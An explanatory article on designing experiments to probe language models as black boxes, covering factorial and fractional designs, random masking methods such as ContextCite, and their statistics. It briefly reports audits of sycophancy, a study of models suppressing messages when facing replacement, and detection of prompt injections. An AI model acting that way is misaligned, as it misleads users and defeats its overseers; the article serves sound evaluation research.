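# Experimental design for black-box probing of language models

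## What does it mean to run a designed experiment on a language model?

In a designed experiment, the investigator chooses in advance which combinations of conditions to test, so that simple arithmetic on the results can separate the effect of one condition from the effects of the others. Agronomists and engineers have worked this way for about a century, and the method can also be applied to language models, the programs behind chatbots. A language model takes a text (the prompt) and continues it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. People who need to know why a model behaves as it does, such as a hospital buying an assistant, often have no access to its internals, but they can still use black-box probing, which means changing the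 input and observing the output.

The factorial experiment, which tries every combination of conditions, goes back to nineteenth-century crop trials at Rothamsted in England. The statistician Ronald Fisher made the general case for it in 1926, against the common advice that an experiment should address one question at a time. Group testing, which looks for a few important items among many by testing items together, began with a 1943 paper by Robert Dorfman on finding the defective members of a large population.

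### The parts of an experiment

Suppose a company runs a health assistant, and an auditor notices that it sometimes gives in when a user insists on something false about a medicine. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means siding with the user's belief at the expense of accuracy. The auditor suspects that three parts of the prompt contribute to it. The user may claim to be a doctor (A). The user may cite a study that does not exist (B). The system prompt, which contains the company's standing instructions to the model, may tell the assistant to be warm and supportive (C).

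Each of these is a factor, something the auditor varies. A level is a setting of a factor, here present or absent. A run is one combination of levels, such as a doctor's claim with no study and no instruction to be supportive. A query is one call to the model. Because the model's wording varies by chance, the auditor usually sends the same run as many queries. The response is what the auditor measures in a run, here the percentage of replies that endorse the false claim.

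Published audits of this question use much the same design on a larger scale. *Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) varied the user's claimed role (four levels), the invented evidence (none, one source or several), whether the false claim came in the opening message or after the model had answered, and whether the system prompt contained the correct answer. This gives 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 48 combinations. The study tested 500 medical questions under every combination on five models, ten times each, for a total of 1.2 million trials.

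Two levels of a factor should differ only in the thing under study. *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries* (Kouzy, Vinjamuri et al., 2026) kept its positive and negative questions identical except for a few key words, such as "effective" and "ineffective". Some factors cannot be combined at every level. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec et al., 2026) compared questions with assertions and varied how certain the user sounded. A plain question has no degree of certainty, so the study varied certainty only among the assertions, which statisticians call nesting. Each of the 40 base questions produced 11 prompts.

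### Explaining one answer, explaining a tendency

Some audits explain a single output. For example, an auditor may want to know which passage in a long article led a model to write a wrong sentence. The factors are the passages, each kept or deleted, and the response is the probability that the model still assigns to the original sentence. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) use this design in *ContextCite*, deleting random sets of sentences from the context and recording the probability of the model's original answer. The results apply only to that answer, because the same passage may be irrelevant to another question.

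Other audits explain a tendency across many tasks. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, tested 23 models in 11 simulated office scenarios. It varied 12 features of the scenarios, including whether the model faced replacement and whether its instructions warned against misbehaviour, and measured whether the model did something its human principals would disapprove of, such as suppressing a message. No single reply matters much in such an audit. Each effect is an average over tasks, so choosing the tasks is as much a part of the design as choosing the factors. Ping and colleagues found that when the user challenged an answer already given, a question prone to sycophancy had about 16 times the odds of a sycophantic reply that an average question had, while a model prone to sycophancy had 5.6 times the odds of an average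 model.

Some interfaces report log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigns to tokens, which let the auditor measure the response almost without noise using one query per run. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use the logit of the answer's probability p, ln(p / (1 − p)), which suits regression better than p because it can take any value, while p must stay between 0 and 1.

Many commercial interfaces return only text, so the auditor must send each run repeatedly and count how often the behaviour occurs. The measured rate is noisy, with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n) for n queries and a true rate p. At a true rate of 20% and 100 queries, that is 4 percentage points. A person or program must also decide whether each reply shows the behaviour. Most of these studies use another language model as the judge, with mixed success. Kouzy and colleagues' judge matched the settled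 human verdict on a conversation's safety in 72.7% of pilot cases.

Repeating a query is pointless when the software always picks the most probable token. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, ran their models this way and got identical outputs each time. They averaged over about 42,000 different factual questions instead of repeated runs.

### Eight runs worked by hand

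In the health assistant example, three factors at two levels each give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 runs. The percentages below are invented, and each represents 100 queries. A plus means the factor is present, and a minus means it is absent.

| Run | A: user claims to be a doctor | B: user cites an invented study | C: system prompt asks for support | Replies that give in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | − | − | − | 4% |
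| 2 | + | − | − | 8% |
| 3 | − | + | − | 6% |
| 4 | + | + | − | 10% |
| 5 | − | − | + | 12% |
| 6 | + | − | + | 16% |
| 7 | − | + | + | 30% |
| 8 | + | + | + | 42% |

The main effect of a factor is the average response with the factor present minus the average with it absent, taken over all settings of the other factors. For the invented study:

(6 + 10 + 30 + 42)/4 − (4 + 8 + 12 + 16)/4 = 22 − 10 = 12 points.

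The same sum gives 6 points for the doctor's claim and 18 for the instruction to be supportive.

The study's effect averages 12 points but varies with the supportive instruction. Without the instruction, the study raises the rate from 6% (the mean of runs 1 and 2) to 8% (runs 3 and 4), or 2 points. With it, the study raises the rate from 14% to 36%, or 22 points. The two factors interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the level of the other. Wu (2017), in *A fresh look at effect aliasing and interactions*, defines the two-factor interaction as half the difference between these conditional effects, a definition he traces to Fisher's 1935 book. Here it is (22 − 2)/2 = 10 points. Halving the difference puts an interaction on the same scale as a main effect, since both are the average of four runs minus the average of the other four.

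If the auditor had changed one thing at a time, the study's measured effect would have depended on the starting prompt. Adding the study to the bare prompt moves the rate from 4% to 6%, while removing it from the full prompt moves the rate from 42% to 16%. Both measurements are correct, but each describes only one starting point. One-at-a-time testing cannot separate a component's main effect from its interactions with the others, which is why Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, rejected it for testing four add-ons to a coding agent.

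One-at-a-time testing also wastes queries. In the table, every main effect compares 400 queries with 400 others, because all eight runs enter every calculation. To match that precision by changing one factor at a time, the auditor would need 1,600 queries instead of 800, with 400 for the starting prompt and 400 for each of three altered prompts. Even so, 800 queries leave a standard error of about 2.4 points on each effect here, so the estimated 2-point interaction between the doctor's claim and the study can't be distinguished from zero.

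### The general expansion

Code each factor as x = +1 when present and x = −1 when absent. Any response over k such factors, however irregular, then has an exact expansion:

f(x) = Σ β_T ∏ x_i

The sum runs over every subset T of the factors, including the empty one, and the product runs over the factors i in T. There are 2^k subsets and 2^k runs, so the runs fix the coefficients completely. Each β_T is the average, over all runs, of the response multiplied by ∏ x_i. The table gives

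f = 16 + 3x_A + 6x_B + 9x_C + x_A x_B + x_A x_C + 5x_B x_C + x_A x_B x_C.

Setting every x to +1 gives 42, the figure for run 8. A main effect is twice its coefficient because going from absent to present raises x by 2, from −1 to +1. The study's coefficient is 6, so its main effect is 12. Under Wu's definition, an interaction effect is also twice its coefficient, so a coefficient of 5 gives an effect of 10.

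An auditor reading other people's results needs to check how the levels were coded, because the coding can change a coefficient even when the language model hasn't changed. A regression on the same eight numbers with levels coded 0 and 1 gives the study a coefficient of 2, because that coefficient measures the study's effect when every other factor is absent.

Whether two factors appear to interact can also depend on the scale used to measure their effects. Kouzy and colleagues compared users whose framing of a cancer treatment agreed with the medical evidence and users whose framing went against it. Framing against the evidence raised the rate of unsafe replies by 13 percentage points when each question stood alone (from 8.2% to 21.2%) and by about 6 points within a continuing conversation (from 2.2% to 8.1%). In percentage points, that looks like an interaction. But the framing multiplied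 the odds of an unsafe reply (unsafe replies divided by safe ones) by about 3 for standalone questions and about 4 in conversations, and their test for an interaction on that scale was not significant (P = 0.57). An auditor should therefore choose the scale before looking at the results.

Herren, Hahn and Alcantara (2026), in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*, describe a more general version of this expansion, the functional ANOVA, which also splits a function into one term per subset of inputs. They observe that people who explain machine-learning models usually have many inputs and evaluations that take little compute, while engineers who study physical simulations have few inputs and evaluations that take a lot. A language-model audit can easily have both many inputs and costly evaluations, with hundreds of passages and a charge for every query.

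### Three assumptions that make screening possible

Testing every combination of ten two-level factors takes 1,024 runs, and twenty factors take more than a million. The number grows even faster with more levels. The 12 factors in Järviniemi and colleagues' study allow about 7.4 million combinations in a single scenario. Auditors therefore run only a selection, which introduces aliasing, where two effects become indistinguishable because the chosen runs always change them together. A small selection can find the important factors only if the response is simpler than the full expansion allows. Statisticians usually assume three kinds of simplicity, any of which could be false of the model under audit.

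Effect sparsity is the assumption that few effects matter, and the evidence for it is encouraging for single answers. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that a given statement usually depended on a handful of sentences, even in a long context. In one example with 98 sentences, 32 random deletions were enough to fit a good predictive model. Effects on a model's tendencies are also somewhat uneven. Seo and colleagues tried eight ways of varying how a user puts forward an answer. Wording an opinion as shared ("we think") mattered a good deal, while changing the user's claimed expertise moved accuracy by at most 0.02. However, they tested the framings separately, so they did not measure the effects of combining them.

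Effect hierarchy is the assumption that main effects tend to be larger than two-factor interactions, which in turn tend to be larger than three-factor ones. The main regression of Järviniemi and colleagues reflects an extreme form of this assumption, with a term for every factor and none for any interaction. The cancer study is a counterexample. Two of its factors were the type of treatment, standard or alternative, and whether the user spoke for or against it. Unsafe replies were most common when users promoted alternative treatments (15.4%) or doubted standard ones (13.4%), and less common when they supported standard treatments (8.7%) or doubted alternative ones (1.6%). From these rates, the interaction is about 9 percentage points, while the main effects are about 5 and 3. This depends partly on how the factors are defined. If the study had made "agrees with the evidence" a factor, the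 same 9 points would have been a main effect. An auditor who can guess which combination matters would benefit from defining it as a factor at the start.

Effect heredity is the assumption that interactions usually accompany main effects. *Structured variable selection and estimation* (2010) distinguishes a strong form, in which an interaction matters only if both of its factors have main effects, from a weak form that requires only one. A 2006 review of 113 data sets found that most published factorial experiments fit the assumption, but none of the data sets involved a language model.

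The results of Ping and colleagues cast doubt on the strong form. When the false claim came in the opening message, citing several invented sources raised the rate of giving in from 1.99% to 3.08%. When the user raised the claim after the model had answered, the same sources lowered the rate from 8.69% to 5.67%. The two settings are not perfectly comparable, because the late challenge counts only conversations in which the model's first answer was correct. Averaged over the two placements, the invented sources appear to lower the rate by about 1 percentage point, half the size of their interaction with placement. An auditor who screened on main effects alone could easily have dropped the evidence factor as unimportant and missed that the direction of its effect depends on when the user makes the claim.

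## How does random masking work, and where does it lose information?

### Removing one part at a time

The simplest way to trace an answer to its context is leave-one-out. The auditor runs the full prompt once, then reruns it with each part removed in turn, so a context of d parts takes d + 1 runs. *AttriBoT* (2024) defines a part's score as the log-probability of the original answer with the full context minus its log-probability with that part deleted.

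The scores describe the prompt the model actually received, which is often the one the auditor cares about. They mislead when the context repeats itself. Suppose a user asks for a date, passages A and B both contain it, and the model gives that date with these invented probabilities:

| | B present | B deleted |
|---|---|---|
| **A present** | 90% | 90% |
| **A deleted** | 90% | 5% |

Deleting only A or only B changes nothing, so both passages score zero. But when both are deleted, the model almost never gives the date. Leave-one-out misses this because it never deletes both passages in the same run.

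Long documents repeat facts often enough to affect masking results. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) searched for repeated facts in a benchmark of questions about long PDFs. In 19.5% of the test questions, a needed fact also appeared outside the location the benchmark lists as the answer's source. The researchers then masked that location and retested four models. With a copy still in the input, 76–94% of previously correct answers stayed correct. Some 41–56% of the previously correct answers stayed correct under this mask but became wrong once the researchers masked every copy they had found. These percentages are rough because each model contributed only 25 to 32 such answers, from cases the researchers had selected. But masking an equal area of random lines changed far fewer answers (4–10%).

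Random masking avoids giving both passages an effect of zero because about a quarter of its runs delete both. Passages A and B each have a main effect of (90 + 90)/2 − (90 + 5)/2 = 42.5 points, averaged over the whole table.

However, the main effects alone don't show whether either passage is enough or the model needs both. Suppose it needs both, so the probability is 90% with both passages and 5% in the other three cells. The main effects are again 42.5 points each. Leave-one-out gives each passage 0 points when either is enough and 85 when both are needed. The interaction also separates the two cases (−42.5 points against +42.5), but an auditor who fits only main effects doesn't estimate it.

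Two extra runs can tell the two cases apart. *SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a set of cited sentences is necessary by deleting them and measuring how far the answer's probability falls. It tests whether they are sufficient by deleting everything else and measuring how well the probability holds up. Passage A is sufficient but unnecessary in the first case, and necessary but insufficient in the second.

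Random masking also begins to miss the effect as the number of copies grows. Any one of m copies matters only in runs that delete all the others, which happens with probability 1/2^(m−1). With two copies, each gets half of the 85 points. With three, each gets a quarter, and with five, each gets about 5 points, which could easily be lost in noise. As Yuan and colleagues point out, no pattern of deletions can show which copy the model read.

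### ContextCite step by step

Much of the current practice goes back to ContextCite, the 2024 method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues. It works as follows:

1. Split the context into d parts, usually sentences.
2. Draw n random masks. Each mask keeps or deletes every part independently, with probability one half.
3. For each mask, give the model the shortened context and the original question, and record y, the logit of the original statement's probability.
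4. Fit a linear surrogate model, which predicts y as a constant b plus the sum of the weights w of the parts that the mask kept.
5. Read each weight as that part's score.

The fourth step uses the LASSO, a regression that penalises large weights. With v_ij = 1 if mask i keeps part j and 0 if it deletes it, the LASSO chooses b and w to minimise

(1/2n) Σ_i (y_i − b − Σ_j w_j v_ij)² + λ Σ_j |w_j|.

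The first term is the prediction error. The second penalizes the total absolute size of the weights, which pushes the weights of unhelpful parts to exactly zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues set λ to 0.01. Each part is present in about half the runs, regardless of which other parts are present, so its weight estimates its main effect on the logit scale, though the penalty shrinks the estimate somewhat towards zero.

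The LASSO penalty makes it possible to work with few masks. In the example with 98 sentences and 32 masks, ordinary regression would have 99 unknowns and only 32 equations, so infinitely many sets of weights would fit perfectly. The penalty favors solutions with few non-zero weights, which is sensible if few sentences matter. In that example, the question was about the weather in Antarctica, and two sentences accounted for most of the answer. Deleting both lowered the logit by about the sum of the drops from deleting each one alone, so a linear surrogate fitted well.

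An additive surrogate would fit the two-copy table badly. The best additive fit to the logits of all four cells predicts 97% with both passages, 71% with either one alone and 16% with neither, while the true figures are 90%, 90% and 5%. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspected that repeated information would cause this kind of problem. They suggest leaving a few masks out of the fit and checking the surrogate's predictions on them.

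The auditor can use one set of masks for a whole response, with no further runs, by computing each sentence's probability under the same deletions and fitting a separate surrogate to each sentence's probabilities.

### How good are the weights?

Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluated the scores in two ways. For the top-k log-probability drop, they deleted the k highest-scoring sentences from the full context and measured how far the log-probability of the original statement fell. For the linear datamodeling score, they drew new random masks, summed the scores of the sentences each mask kept, and computed the rank correlation between these sums and the model's actual probabilities.

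A random mask of 98 sentences nearly always keeps between 39 and 59 of them, so a high linear datamodeling score shows that the surrogate predicts the model's behaviour when about half the context's sentences are removed. The log-probability drop instead measures change from the full context, which is closer to what most auditors want to know.

The ContextCite paper tested the small open models Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on up to 1,000 examples from each of three benchmarks: questions about Wikipedia articles, questions that draw on several documents, and news summaries. With 32 masks, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out and scores based on attention weights, gradients and similarity of meaning. It improved further with more masks, up to 256. The Wikipedia articles averaged 166 sentences, so leave-one-out used about five times as many runs there. When k = 1, no method can beat leave-one-out,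 because it directly measures the drop from removing one source, so the informative comparisons are k = 3, k = 5 and the rank correlation.

With single words as the parts, the method's predictions correlated less closely with the model's probabilities, though it still matched or beat the alternatives. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because a statement may depend on many words at once, and because words depend on each other more than sentences do.

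ContextCite can also help find prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a document to take over the model's answer. It ranked the injected text first in 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B. On Phi-3-mini, it did so for 90% of hand-written attacks and 85% of machine-optimised ones, in sets of only 20 and 22. One of its misses was an injection that only slightly changed the answer.

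Later results are more mixed. Chuang and colleagues treated ContextCite's top sentences as citations and had GPT-4o judge whether they supported the statement. Increasing the number of masks, and therefore model runs, from 32 to 256 raised the average F1 score, which combines the precision and completeness of the citations, from 64.3 to 68.9. LongCite-8B, a model trained to write its own citations, scored 72.0. But the benchmark measures whether the cited sentences support a statement, while ContextCite is designed to find the sentences that caused the model to write it. A sentence can cause a statement without supporting it if the model misreads the sentence.

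Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, ran a test closer to the method's purpose. In principle, if a model answers from memory, no passage should receive much weight. They replaced a fact in the retrieved passages, typically a date, with a false one and asked the model again. If it repeated the original fact, it was relying on memory, and if it gave the false one, it was relying on the passages. They then measured how well various scores separated the two kinds of claim by AUROC, the probability that a score correctly ranks a random pair of claims, one of each kind. ContextCite with 64 masks reached 0.507, where guessing gives 0.5. Leave-one-out did slightly better, at 0.541 to 0.667 across six models. Comparing the model's predictions at the disputed token with and without the whole context averaged 0.79.

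That result suggests ContextCite is poor at detecting when a model answers from memory. It is weaker evidence about whether the method can rank passages within a single answer, since scores can order those passages correctly without being comparable across answers. Redundant evidence probably also contributes to the poor result, because several retrieved passages often contain the same fact.

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect of redundancy on ContextCite, using 128 masks over blocks of text. When the needed fact appeared once, the block containing it ranked 2.7 on average. When the fact had copies, the official block ranked 13.0 and received about a third of its usual score. The score was split among the copies, which together received about as much as a single source normally would. This fits the arithmetic above for two or three copies.

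Computing requirements and model access also limit the method. *Tokengeist* (2026) applies ContextCite to conversations with AI agents, which takes 64 passes over the conversation for each attribution, while attention-based scores take one. The method also needs the probability of a fixed answer, so *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) could run it only on a local machine, not through an interface that returns only text.

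### What chance costs

Random masks separate the parts only on average. In any particular set of masks, some parts will happen to be present and absent together, so the auditor will find it hard to tell their effects apart.

In the +1/−1 coding, each part has a column of n values, one for each run. The correlation between two random columns has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n, which is about 0.18 for 32 runs. That is modest, but 98 sentences form 98 × 97/2 = 4,753 pairs. Two columns have a correlation of at least 0.625, positive or negative, when they agree or disagree in at least 26 of the 32 runs. The binomial probability of this is about 0.00054, so we expect two or three such pairs among the 4,753.

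Most of these pairs will consist of two irrelevant sentences and do no harm. A given important sentence has only about a 5% chance of being in such a pair, but typically about two other sentences will correlate with it at 0.44 or more. If the important sentence raises the logit by 4, an auditor who looks at one of those other sentences on its own will see an apparent effect of about 1.75 in one direction or the other. The LASSO fits all the sentences together and can often correct this, but with more sentences than runs it isn't guaranteed to choose the right one. Yuan and colleagues found ContextCite's rankings only moderately stable between 64 and 128 masks, so they reported only averages.

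Statisticians were already debating random designs in the 1950s, when F. E. Satterthwaite proposed "random balance" experiments, which choose their runs at random from all possible combinations. Anscombe (1959), in *Quick Analysis Methods for Random Balance Screening Experiments*, calculated how much precision these designs lose. If two factors' columns have correlation ρ, estimating both effects together multiplies the variance of each estimate by 1/(1 − ρ²). Over random arrangements, ρ² averages 1/(n − 1), where n is the number of runs. In Anscombe's example, with 12 runs and eight factors, ρ² averaged 0.09, as the formula predicts, but reached 0.375 for one pair. Anscombe recommended at least 16 runs for two-level factors, so that ρ² between two factors would exceed 0.25 in only about 5% of cases.

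With several factors the overlaps add up. Suppose an auditor has 15 factors and fits them all by least squares, the ordinary regression without a penalty. In an orthogonal design, where every pair of columns has zero correlation, each coefficient has variance σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of the noise in a run. For random runs the variance is about σ²/(n − p − 2), where p is the number of factors. This formula is exact for factors drawn from a normal distribution and approximate for factors that are only present or absent. The ratio of the two variances is

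n/(n − p − 2).

With 32 runs this ratio is 32/15, so random runs give about 2.1 times the variance of orthogonal ones. With 64 runs the ratio is about 1.4, and with 320 it is 320/303, which means the variance is about 6% higher.

The loss shrinks as runs accumulate because the columns overlap less by chance. At 32 runs, the other 14 columns can together reproduce on average 14/31, or 45%, of the variation in any one column, and only the remainder helps to isolate that factor's effect. At 320 runs, they can reproduce about 4%. The formula also shows that the auditor needs p + 2 extra random runs, here 17, to match an orthogonal design, whatever the precision. So 49 random runs give the same precision as 32 orthogonal ones, and 337 give the same precision as 320.

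This matters in practice to an auditor who has to count behaviours. Sending 32 random masks 100 times each uses 3,200 queries and leaves the full factor of 2.1 in variance from sampling noise. If the auditor instead draws a new mask for each of the 3,200 queries, the 17 extra runs become negligible.

If the response were perfectly additive and the auditor could measure it exactly, least squares would recover all 15 effects from 32 random runs despite the correlations between columns, provided no column was an exact combination of the others. But real responses contain interactions, which act as noise in a surrogate with only main effects, even when the log-probabilities are exact. In the two-passage table, with 32 runs, the interaction adds a random error with a standard deviation of about 7.5 points to the estimated effect of every other part of the context.

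### Why randomise at all?

Random masks are as easy to make for 872 sentences (the longest article in Cohen-Wang and colleagues' tests) as for 98, and the number of runs doesn't have to suit the number of parts. An auditor who finds 32 runs too few can draw 32 more and refit, while a planned design may lose its balance if the auditor stops early or adds a few runs. Anscombe listed simplicity as an advantage of random balance, though he suspected that a systematic design, correctly analysed, might always be more efficient.

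Random masks also have no fixed aliasing pattern. A planned fraction of the possible runs confounds the same effects every time the auditor uses it, so if a large interaction is aliased with a main effect, repeating the audit on a thousand prompts repeats the mistake. With new random masks for each prompt, the interaction raises the estimate on some prompts and lowers it on others, and the errors tend to cancel in the average. Anscombe asked of random designs that work well on average, "should I trust to one now on this occasion?", and the averaging does help less when the audit concerns a single answer.

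The theory of sparse recovery offers a further argument. It asks how many measurements are enough to find k important parts among d when the response is additive. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite a result that random masks need a number of runs proportional to k log d, so squaring the number of sentences only doubles the runs. A common condition for such results is the restricted isometry property. A design matrix X, suitably scaled, has it for sparsity k if

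(1 − δ)‖w‖² ≤ ‖Xw‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖w‖²

for some small δ and every set of weights w with at most k non-zero entries. Roughly, any k columns are close to orthogonal, so no small group of parts can pass for another.

Random matrices with n runs have this property for k up to the order of n/log d, according to *Average-case Hardness of RIP Certification* (2016), while most deterministic constructions reach only the order of √n. *The road to deterministic matrices with the restricted isometry property* (2012) attributes this "square-root bottleneck" to the usual methods of proof, which cannot establish the property for larger k, so the limit partly reflects what mathematicians can prove about deterministic constructions. *Explicit restricted isometries with $k=m^{2/3-o(1)}$* (2026) raises the limit to nearly n^(2/3).

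These results describe very large designs, so we can infer little from them about an audit with 32 runs. If we set every unknown constant to 1, then for n = 32 runs and d = 98 sentences, n/log d is about 7 and √n is about 6. At this size, the random design's theoretical advantage is too small to settle which design is better.

The guarantees also assume that the response is additive and sparse. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) object in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* that surrogate methods have no formal guarantee of accuracy on modern models and can fail when parts of the context interact. Their alternative estimates every leave-one-out score to a chosen accuracy, and the number of model evaluations it needs does not grow with prompt length. It assumes that the higher-order effects of partly suppressing tokens decay quickly, and it needs the model's gradients, so a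 black-box auditor cannot use it. Because it estimates leave-one-out scores, it would also give both passages in the two-copy table a score of zero.

Other work on the LASSO supports planning the design. Stallrich (2023), in *An Optimal Design Framework for Lasso Sign Recovery*, proved that orthogonal columns are ideal when the experimenter does not know whether the important effects are positive or negative. When the signs are known, small positive correlations, equal for every pair of columns, are better. An auditor looking for the passages behind an answer can often guess that the signs are positive, meaning that those passages raise the answer's probability. But with more parts than runs, no design can be fully orthogonal, so planning can only limit the overlap between columns.

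An auditor can get some of the benefit of planning while still using random masks. The correlations depend only on the masks, so the auditor can compute them before sending any queries. Anscombe described a version of random balance that shuffles each column so that a factor appears equally often at each level. The auditor can also draw a thousand sets of masks, discard those in which two parts nearly always appear together, and run the set with the smallest overlaps.

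## How do fractional and screening designs save queries?

Random masks leave every pair of parts slightly correlated by chance. A fractional factorial design removes these correlations by using a balanced subset of the possible runs. But the auditor can no longer tell some main effects from some interactions, and has to choose which ones.

### Seven parts in eight runs

Testing every combination of seven parts of a prompt, A to G, would take an auditor 2⁷ = 128 runs. The auditor can instead write out the eight runs of a full design in A, B and C, with plus for present and minus for absent, and set the other four parts by multiplying signs: D = AB, E = AC, F = BC and G = ABC. In run 1, A and B are both absent, and minus times minus is plus, so D is present.

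Suppose also that a behaviour occurs at an average rate of 20%, that A adds 10 points to the rate, that A and B interact by 6 points, and that nothing else affects the rate. Each run's rate is then 20 + 5x_A + 3x_A x_B.

| Run | A | B | C | D = AB | E = AC | F = BC | G = ABC | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | − | − | − | + | + | + | − | 18% |
| 2 | + | − | − | − | − | + | + | 22% |
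| 3 | − | + | − | − | + | − | + | 12% |
| 4 | + | + | − | + | − | − | − | 28% |
| 5 | − | − | + | + | − | − | + | 18% |
| 6 | + | − | + | − | + | − | − | 22% |
| 7 | − | + | + | − | − | + | − | 12% |
| 8 | + | + | + | + | + | + | + | 28% |

Any two columns agree in four runs and disagree in four, so their correlation is exactly zero. The estimate for A is correct:

(22 + 28 + 22 + 28)/4 − (18 + 12 + 18 + 12)/4 = 25 − 15 = 10 points.

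The estimate for D is not:

(18 + 28 + 18 + 28)/4 − (22 + 12 + 22 + 12)/4 = 23 − 17 = 6 points.

D does nothing, but its column is identical to the column for the interaction of A and B, so the analysis attributes the interaction's effect to D. Repeating the runs would not help, because the error comes from the choice of runs and not from noise. The error can also hide a real effect. If D lowered the rate by 6 points, the two effects would cancel and the auditor would drop D as unimportant.

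The remedy is a foldover, which adds the mirror image of every run:

| Mirror image of run | A | B | D | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | + | − | 28% |
| 2 | − | + | + | 12% |
| 3 | + | − | + | 22% |
| 4 | − | − | − | 18% |
| 5 | + | + | − | 28% |
| 6 | − | + | + | 12% |
| 7 | + | − | + | 22% |
| 8 | − | − | − | 18% |

In these eight runs, D's apparent effect is 17 − 23 = −6 points. Over all 16 runs it averages to zero, while A's effect stays at 10. Reversing every level changes the sign of x_A but not of x_A x_B, so subtracting a mirror image from its original removes every two-factor interaction. (Some estimators of Shapley values use the same trick, under the name of paired sampling.)

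The 16 runs also reveal the 6-point interaction, but they don't show which pair of parts produces it, because AB, CG and EF still share one column. A is the only part with a main effect, so weak heredity suggests AB. Four more runs that vary only A and B would test that guess.

Leave-one-out also takes eight runs for seven parts, but with equal numbers of queries per run, its estimates have four times the variance of the eight-run design's. An auditor can also fold over leave-one-out, as Woods and Lewis (2015) explain in *Design of Experiments for Screening*. This adds the empty prompt and each part on its own, so d parts take 2d + 2 runs. Averaging a part's effect in the full prompt with its effect in the empty one gives a main effect free of two-factor interactions. For the two passages that both contained a date, this gives (0 + 85)/2 = 42.5 points each, whereas leave-one-out alone gave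 zero. With seven parts, this design takes 16 runs, the same as the folded-over fraction, but its estimates again have four times the variance.

### Which effects a design can separate

Multiplying both sides of D = AB by D gives ABD = +1 in every run, since any sign times itself is plus. Statisticians call a product that stays constant over the whole design a word, and the list of all the words is the defining relation. The product of two words is also a word, so the four rules that set D, E, F and G produce 2⁴ − 1 = 15 of them:

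- seven with three letters: ABD, ACE, AFG, BCF, BEG, CDG, DEF
- seven with four letters: ABCG, ABEF, ACDF, ADEG, BCDE, BDFG, CEFG
- one with seven letters: ABCDEFG

The auditor finds which effects share a column with a given effect by multiplying that effect by each word and cancelling any letter that appears twice. For D, the three-letter words containing D give the interactions AB, CG and EF. The effect of D estimated from eight runs is therefore the sum of D's main effect, those three interactions and some higher-order ones. The foldover reverses the sign of every word with an odd number of letters, so only the seven four-letter words remain constant over all 16 runs.

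A design's resolution is the length of its shortest word, written as a Roman numeral.

| Resolution | Main effects | Two-factor interactions | Runs needed for seven parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| III | Separate from each other, but some share a column with two-factor interactions | Some share a column with main effects | 8 |
| IV | Separate from each other and from two-factor interactions | Some share a column with each other | 16 |
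| V | Separate from each other and from two-factor interactions | Separate from each other, but some share a column with three-factor interactions | 64 |

For seven parts, 32 runs are too few for resolution V. A 32-run design has three words, and each letter appears in at most two of them. The three words therefore have at most 14 letters in total, so at least one has four letters or fewer.

Resolution III suits a first screen when the auditor expects small interactions. Resolution IV is safer for prompts because the sycophancy and cancer-treatment studies found sizeable interactions. Resolution V is worth the extra queries when the auditor wants to estimate the interactions themselves.

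A resolution V design can leave two-factor interactions confounded with three-factor interactions. Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, trained small language models with five changes to the architecture or training method, each switched on or off. The study used the 16 of 32 combinations in which an odd number of changes was on, and trained each one twice. With this selection, the interaction between any two changes can't be estimated separately from the interaction among the other three. The largest interaction estimate was about 0.012 units of prediction loss, compared with 0.098 for the largest main effect, and it could have come from either the pair or the other three changes. Training each combination twice reduced the noise but didn't separate the two interactions.

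The repeats were useful because they provided an estimate of the noise. With 16 runs and 16 coefficients, no data is left over for estimating it. A standard workaround assumes that most effects are zero and infers the noise from the spread of the estimated effects. Here many of the effects were real, so the workaround gave about 0.020, nearly six times the 0.0036 estimated from the repeated runs. An auditor who counts behaviours should therefore estimate the noise from repeated queries.

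### Fewer runs or fewer queries?

A fractional design always saves runs, but it saves queries only if each run needs few of them. Suppose an auditor can send 1,280 queries to test the seven parts. With the folded-over design, the auditor sends each of the 16 runs 80 times. With the full design, the auditor sends each of the 128 runs 10 times. Either way, the auditor estimates each main effect by comparing 640 queries with 640 others.

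Chen (2026), in *The precision of fractional factorial designs under randomization*, analysed this comparison for experiments that randomly assign a fixed number of units, such as test questions, to the runs. In the example above, each run in the 16-run design has eight times the weight in the estimate and eight times as many queries as a run in the full design. Each run therefore contributes 8²/8 = 8 times as much variance, but there are an eighth as many runs, so this calculation gives the same total variance. If the aliased effects differ between units, the fraction's true variance is slightly lower on average, but the usual variance estimate does not detect this gain.

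Whether a fractional design is worth using depends on how the response is measured. If the interface reports log-probabilities, one query per run is enough, and the fraction cuts 128 queries to 16 or 8. If the auditor has to count behaviours over hundreds of queries, the fraction saves almost no queries and adds aliasing. It is then better to spread the queries over as many different runs as possible, unless someone has to write or check each prompt by hand.

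Chen also shows that a fraction drawn at random from its family gives unbiased estimates. In the seven-part example, the auditor could toss a coin to choose between D = AB and D = −AB, which would credit D with 6 or −6 points. For a single prompt, this only makes the error unpredictable. But an auditor with a thousand prompts can draw new signs for each one, and the errors then tend to cancel in the average, as they do with random masks, while the parts' columns stay uncorrelated.

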